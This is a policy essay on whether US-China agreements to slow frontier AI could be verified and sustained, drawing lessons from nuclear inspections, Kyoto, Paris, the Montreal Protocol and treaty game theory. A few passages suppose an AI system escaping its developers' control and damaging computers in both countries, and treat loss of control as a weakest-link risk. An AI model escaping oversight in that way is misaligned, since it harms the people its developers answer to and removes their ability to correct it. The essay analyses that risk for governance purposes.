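Speed is a more serious difference. In the example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, both countries pause training but their computing power keeps growing. At the start, a country that secretly resumed training would need 12 months to catch the leader, but after two years it would need only 5.7. In the model, once this time falls below about 6.9 months, deterring cheating costs more than the agreement is worth, so the agreement holds for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These figures come from assumptions, not measurements,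 but they suggest that a pause should limit the growth of chip stocks as well as training.

Nuclear inspections developed much more slowly. Ansari cites a researcher who expects comparable AI institutions to take "years or decades".

Nuclear monitors also have the advantage of being able to detect test explosions. An international network, planned to have about 300 stations, detected all six of North Korea's known tests. An AI developer, by contrast, can test a model inside its own building. The building's electricity use may show that a large cluster is running, but not what the model can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that inspectors have no equivalent of a radiation detector for AI. Researchers are studying how models work internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

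AI might be easier to negotiate over than weapons in only one respect, the danger of accidents. An escaped AI agent can damage computers in both countries within hours, which benefits neither government. Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments. AI has caused no comparable crisis. The July attack on Hugging Face alarmed many people in the industry, but two months later Trump still called an AI takeover a hoax.

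### Whether chips can play the part of uranium

Those who think AI arms control is feasible usually start with chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how researchers have borrowed the idea of controlling a physical input, because software is hard to check. A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and training a frontier model currently requires thousands of advanced chips, both of which inspectors can count.

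Baker argues that, with enough preparation, checking chips would be no harder than the tasks inspectors managed in nuclear arms control. Governments would have to disclose where their data centres are, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their nuclear bases. He estimates that inspecting large data centres, counting inspectors and interruptions but not new hardware, would cost no more than governments already accept for nuclear inspections, on which the IAEA spent about $150 million in 2022. He also points out that every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA's inspections began with research reactors and later expanded to all of a country's nuclear facilities.

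Scher and colleagues add that gathering nearly all AI chips into monitored sites would make it easier for other countries to disable them if their owner persistently broke the agreement. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies here too, because a rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets. Hendrycks and colleagues already expect rivals to sabotage each other's AI projects, and a country that feared this might prefer to keep its chips scattered.

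The main reply is that chips are comparable to uranium only until training ends, because a finished model does not contain the chips that trained it, whereas a bomb contains its uranium. Anyone who steals the model file can copy it onto a hard drive. Inspectors can also estimate how many bombs a missing quantity of uranium could make. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for one. No such figure exists for missing chips, because better algorithms keep reducing the number needed to train a given model.

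Chips would still matter after training, because running thousands of copies of a large model takes many chips. A thief with a stolen model and a few computers could do some damage, perhaps a great deal if the model is good at hacking, but could not run a large research programme. So controlling chips is better suited to preventing a country from secretly overtaking its rival than to keeping a dangerous model away from criminals.

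Controlling the software itself has little precedent. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, the closest case dates from 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, a mostly Western group that coordinates export controls and does not include China, added "intrusion software" to its list. Security researchers complained that the wording also covered tools they used to defend computers. The United States spent years renegotiating it and did not issue its own rule until 2021. The United States and China would struggle to agree on which algorithms to ban, given how long allies needed to define one kind of hacking tool.

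Katzke and Futerman apply Coe and Vaynman's theory and conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military uses of AI are hard to distinguish from civilian ones and AI is integrated into too many other systems. They think a treaty limited to superintelligence has better prospects, because each country would save so much by avoiding superintelligence that both would accept inspections that reveal some secrets. The formula partly supports this view. If the savings from a deal, *S*, rise from 2 to 20, the deal holds without monitoring, even when successful cheating gains a country 20. But *S* is that large only for a government that considers the race very dangerous. For a government that expects superintelligence to be safe in its own hands, *S* would be near 2 and the gain from cheating near 20, so the deal would need monitoring that catches 94% of cheating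 attempts.

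## What climate agreements show

In July 1997, the US Senate voted on an objection similar to the China objection. Governments were due to meet in Kyoto, Japan, five months later to finish a treaty that would set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions for rich countries but exempt developing countries, including China. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), known as the Byrd-Hagel resolution after its two main sponsors, opposed American participation in any such treaty. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records 95 votes in favour and none against.

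The senators set two conditions. Developing countries had to accept "new specific scheduled commitments" in the same period as the United States, and the treaty could not seriously harm the American economy. The first condition is conditional restraint. The second allowed an opponent to reject a treaty even if China had accepted every limit in it. Senators who wanted a climate treaty, such as John Kerry, voted for the resolution alongside senators who wanted none, so the vote doesn't show how many would have accepted limits if China had. People who cite China as a reason to oppose AI rules are probably divided in the same way.

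### From Kyoto to the second American withdrawal

American negotiators knew what the Senate wanted. Byrd (1998) told the Senate in *Global Climate Change* that Kerry and Chuck Hagel were among the senators who had joined the delegation in Kyoto. The Kyoto Protocol nevertheless required only rich countries to cut emissions, to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. President Bill Clinton's administration signed it but never submitted it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, partly because it exempted China and India.

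The Senate's 95–0 vote for the Byrd-Hagel Resolution left no doubt that Kyoto would fall short of a two-thirds majority. Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* goes slightly too far in arguing that the United States never ratified Kyoto because the treaty violated the resolution. The resolution was "non-binding", as an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997) noted on the day of the vote.

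Barack Obama and Xi Jinping got around this problem in November 2014 by each setting climate targets. Obama promised to cut American emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. According to the White House, Xi promised that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030 and that about 20% of its energy would come from non-fossil sources by then. The Environmental and Energy Study Institute (EESI, 2014) noted that China had never before set a date for limiting its emissions. In the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (White House, 2014), both leaders also backed a global agreement "applicable to all Parties", which would end the exemption that senators had objected to.

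Mitch McConnell, the incoming Senate majority leader and a co-sponsor of the Byrd-Hagel resolution, called the deal an "unrealistic plan", according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014). The promises were unequal, since China could let its emissions grow for another 16 years. China might have been on track to reach its emissions peak anyway, according to the political science blog Duck of Minerva. China's energy target was more demanding, because it required the country to add 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of nuclear, wind, solar and other zero-emission power.

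Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement a year later. Each sets its own target and reports on its progress, and none faces a penalty for missing the target. Obama could therefore join without a Senate vote, and Donald Trump could leave without one, as he did in 2020. Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026. KJZZ's *United Nations report highlights significant increase in U.S. climate pollution* (2026) reports that the administration is trying to withdraw from all UN climate work. The UN climate secretariat's 2026 table of national emissions inventories lists no submission date for the United States (UNFCCC, 2026).

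China stayed in the Paris Agreement while the United States withdrew, rejoined and withdrew again. An official in Beijing could reasonably conclude that an American president's promise on AI would last only until the next election. The objection that the other side isn't bound would then apply to the United States.

### What both countries' emissions did

The *2025 report* (2025) from EDGAR, the European Commission's emissions database, gives these figures for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, in millions of tonnes.

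| | 1990 | 2005 | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2,414 | 6,236 | 10,750 | 13,125 |
| United States | 4,984 | 5,888 | 5,133 | 4,632 |
| European Union | 3,806 | 3,686 | 3,082 | 2,462 |

The senators of 1997 were right about where emissions would grow. From 1990 to 2005, the countries that now make up the European Union cut their emissions by 120 million tonnes, while China's rose by 3,800 million. Between 2005 and 2024, China added more than five tonnes for every tonne the United States cut. These figures support the claim that "restraint alone is useless" if it means that restraint by some countries could not make the world's emissions fall.

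Europe's emissions cuts reduced the problem whatever China did, though they did not solve it. The US cuts are a poor test of restraint. US emissions fell by 21% after 2005 largely because cheap natural gas replaced coal, and much of the fall came while no treaty limited the United States.

China's emissions have also stopped climbing steeply. They grew by about 5.6% a year from 2005 to 2015 and by 2.2% a year from 2015 to 2024. In 2025, China's total greenhouse gas emissions rose by only 0.1%, according to EDGAR's *GHG emissions of all world countries* (2026). American emissions rose by 2.2%, the largest absolute increase among the biggest emitters.

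The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil emissions will fall this year by 0.9% in China and 1.3% in the United States. These declines may not last. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes the small global decline mainly to the oil shock that followed the conflict with Iran. China's oil emissions are set to fall by 4.6%, while its coal emissions rise slightly. Still, China's emissions may peak several years earlier than Xi promised, during a period when the United States left the Paris Agreement twice.

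### Who moved whom

Investment changed even more. China spent only slightly more on energy than the United States in 2015, but by 2025 it was spending almost as much as the United States and the European Union combined, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global energy investment set to rise to $3.3 trillion in 2025*. Shipping Telegraph's *China leads global record energy investment* puts China's clean-energy investment at more than $625 billion in 2024, nearly double the 2015 figure. On a broader measure that includes electric vehicles, American investment in 2025 was $378 billion, according to BloombergNEF (2026), and China's was $800 billion, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Energy Transition Investment Grew in 2025 Despite Major Obstacles*.

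The Chinese figure was 4% lower than the year before, because Beijing had made new wind and solar plants sell their power at market prices. The research firm Rhodium Group found that clean investment worldwide fell in the first half of 2026 and that China accounted for most of the decline, although the IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) projects that investment in China will grow 7% over the full year. Whether it rises or falls, Chinese investment seems to follow China's domestic policy much more closely than it follows American climate policy.

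Head Topics' *China and the U.S. are still the biggest polluters* (2026) traces China's effort to limit its emissions growth to decisions about twenty years ago, when its leaders wanted to move beyond low-cost manufacturing and clean up the air in its cities. Neither reason depends on American restraint. China acted because it found a profitable way to do so, so the claim that "one mover can bring the other along" is at best half right about Washington.

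It is a better description of Germany. From 2000, Germany paid generous prices for solar power, which created a large market for panels. Chinese factories grew to supply it and panel prices collapsed, which made solar power attractive to countries with little interest in the climate. Germany helped to eliminate a cost rather than persuading China to accept it.

An American law that funded better safety methods might have a similar effect on AI. If those methods let developers test and control a model with almost no delay or loss of performance, Chinese companies would have little reason to refuse them. That fits Fudenberg and Koh's result that faster safety research makes a slowdown easier to sustain.

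However, the two countries' rivalry has helped the climate in a way that it does not help AI safety. The IEA notes that the US supported clean energy partly to challenge China's position in the supply chains. Competition to sell solar panels and batteries reduces a danger both countries share, but competition to build the most capable AI may produce systems that endanger them both.

### How much of a cut leaks abroad

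The second half of the objection that senators raised in 1997 was about leakage. They feared that jobs and factories would move to exempt countries. Economists define the leakage rate as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. If Europe cuts 100 million tonnes and other countries emit 14 million more as a result, leakage is 14% and global emissions still fall by 86 million tonnes.

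Cutting emissions in one region can raise them elsewhere in two main ways. A steel company that pays for its emissions may lose customers to foreign competitors that don't. And when a large region burns less oil and coal, world prices fall and other countries burn more.

Most estimates of leakage come from computer models of the world economy. Economists put a carbon price on one group of countries, let trade and prices adjust, and compare emissions with a run that has no carbon price. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion reviewed 25 such studies in 2014 and found leakage rates between 5% and 25%, with an average of 14%. The estimates depend heavily on the models' assumptions. In a 2005 model, Mustafa Babiker got a rate as high as 130% when heavy industry could relocate easily, which means the policy would raise world emissions.

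In a 2019 study, Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan looked for leakage in trade records and found no evidence that the European Union's carbon market had pushed manufacturing emissions abroad. But the companies it covered had received most of their permits free, so the finding is weak evidence about the effects of a stricter policy.

The European Union addresses this with a border charge, which importers have owed since January 2026 on steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Suppose making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a European producer pays €75 for each tonne emitted. An importer would owe €150 per tonne of steel, less whatever the manufacturer had already paid for those emissions in its own country. The European Union is phasing the charge in, so importers owe less at first. In Branger and Quirion's review, border charges reduced average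 leakage from 14% to 6%.

The deduction gives foreign governments a reason to copy the policy, because a government that charges its own steelmakers keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, just before the European charge began. China had planned for years to add more industries, so the charge may have affected only the timing.

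### A border charge for AI

The simplest equivalent for AI services is a rule that every frontier model sold in the United States must pass the same tests, wherever its developer is based. American customers could no longer avoid the cost of testing by switching to an untested Chinese service. Like Europe's charge, the rule would protect domestic companies only in their home market. An American company would still compete with untested models in Brazil or Indonesia unless those countries required the tests too.

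It would also have a gap that the steel charge lacks, because anyone can download an open-weight model, while steel has to pass through a port. Developers should be less likely to move training abroad than customers are to switch to foreign models, because training still requires thousands of chips.

Chips travel the other way, from the United States and its partners to the rest of the world. A government could license them only to data centres whose owners accept the same training limits and inspections that American companies accept. Present export controls instead restrict data centres because they serve companies headquartered in China, however carefully those companies train their models, so the controls give the companies no reason to be more careful. Washington would have to offer relief in exchange for compliance to create the kind of incentive that the deduction creates in the European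 charge.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a successful environmental treaty. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, because they damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Every country eventually joined. According to the UN's 2022 scientific assessment, members had phased out almost 99% of the substances the treaty bans, and the ozone layer over most of the world should return to its 1980 condition around 2040.

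A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont of the United States, expected it could sell substitutes. Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, and later to refuse products that contained them. A country outside the treaty would lose export markets and, in time, its supply of CFCs. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund that paid for new equipment. China joined in 1991, after members agreed to set up the fund.

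The United States also had good reason to act even if no other country followed. In the late 1980s, the government estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of roughly $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It estimated that acting alone would cost the same and bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion, so the fact that China was not bound would not have changed the decision.

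A later episode bears on whether China can be held to such a treaty. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, which should have been falling towards zero, had been rising since about 2012. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities raided illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. Foreign scientists had detected the violation without entering China, but it took them more than five years. Air sampling cannot detect a secret training run, and violations of an AI agreement would have to be found sooner.

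### Small agreements and large clubs

The economist Scott Barrett explained in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) why treaties like Kyoto are hard to sustain. No world government exists to punish a country that leaves, so an agreement lasts only if each member does better by staying.

Suppose ten countries each decide whether to cut emissions. A cut costs the country that makes it 2.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. No country would cut alone, because the cost exceeds its own benefit. This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players. The members of an agreement cut only if at least three of them do so together, since each then gains at least 3 for a cost of 2.5.

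| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets | Does it leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0, because the other two stop cutting | No |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3, because the other three carry on | Yes |
| 10 | 7.5 | 9, because the other nine carry on | Yes |

Only the agreement of three lasts, although all ten countries would be far better off if everyone cut. If a cut costs 8.5 instead, an agreement of nine can last, but each country would gain only 1.5 even if all ten cut. Barrett concludes from his model that a treaty nearly every country joins and keeps usually improves little on what countries would have done anyway. The Paris Agreement, where countries choose their own targets, fits that description fairly well.

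William Nordhaus proposed a remedy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Club members agree on a carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. In the example, a country that leaves the agreement of ten gets 9 instead of 7.5, so a tariff that costs it more than 1.5 would keep it in. The penalty only has to exceed what a country gains by leaving, which is much less than the 7.5 it gets from cooperation. In his simulations of 15 regions, low tariffs held together a large club when the agreed carbon price was modest, but worked much less well when it was high.

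A club needs big members at the start, because losing access to a small market puts little pressure on other countries to join. For AI, the United States and China would be big enough, given their joint hold over the supply of chips. They would find it harder to put this kind of pressure on each other, because they already restrict each other's trade for other reasons. China would gain nothing by joining a club if it expected the US chip controls to continue.

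### Two parties instead of two hundred

In Barrett's example, an agreement is much easier to sustain between two countries than among many. With only two countries and a cut that costs 1.5, each gets 0.5 if both cut. If one leaves, the other stops as well and both get 0, so neither wants to leave. In a group of ten, a country that leaves can still benefit from the other nine's cuts, but in a group of two nobody else is left to keep cutting. Frontier AI is close to the two-country case for now, since Scher and colleagues expect the next developer after the Americans and Chinese to need a couple of years to catch up.

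This reasoning treats the other side's cut as a pure benefit, which is roughly true of emissions. A country that keeps burning coal gets cheaper steel but gains no power over a neighbour that stopped, whereas a country that keeps racing in AI might gain such power. Suppose the country that races alone gains an extra 3 and the one that restrains itself loses 3. The racer then gets 4 and the other gets −3.5 for as long as nobody notices. Both would still prefer joint restraint at 0.5 to a joint race at 0. But a cheater has much more to gain from a short violation, and its victim has much more to lose, so the two countries need fast detection, which climate agreements have managed without.

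However, a reckless AI developer also endangers itself. The United States bears only part of the harm from its emissions, which is spread across the whole world, but if an American company lost control of a powerful AI system, Americans would probably be among the first to suffer. A government that took this danger seriously could have reason to hold back regardless of what its rival did, as the United States had with CFCs. That depends on how large it estimates the danger to be. Officials had estimates of the harm from CFCs in dollars and lives, but for loss of control they have only surveys of opinion.

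Partial success is also worth less for some AI risks. Barrett distinguishes problems in which everyone's efforts add up from problems in which the outcome depends on the least careful participant. In climate change, efforts add up, so a leakage rate of 14% still leaves 86% of the benefit. AI-enabled cyberattacks and fraud are similar, since preventing some of them still reduces the harm. Loss of control over an AI system is closer to the second kind of problem, because a single project outside the agreement could cause the disaster that the others had avoided.

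Although a company that wants superintelligence has no substitute for a more capable model, most of China's AI Plus targets do not require one. A cap above today's largest models would therefore still allow those uses, much as the ozone treaty let people keep their refrigerators.

AI's shorter timeline is the hardest difference to overcome. Eighteen years passed between the Kyoto and Paris agreements, and a country that did little in that time could still build wind farms afterwards. The American lead in AI is only months, and a government that expects the race to end soon cannot count on another round of talks.

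The 2014 announcement may still be the best model for a bargain with Beijing. China made a commitment because the two countries did not have to promise the same thing. The United States, which had emitted longer, would cut its emissions first, and China's would stop growing later. An AI agreement on that pattern might hold American companies at a level of training compute that Chinese companies had not yet reached, and let the Chinese companies grow to that level. Beijing would find that easier to accept than a freeze on both countries. In the first years, only American companies would have to stop increasing their compute, and American senators would object to that imbalance, as they did in 1997.
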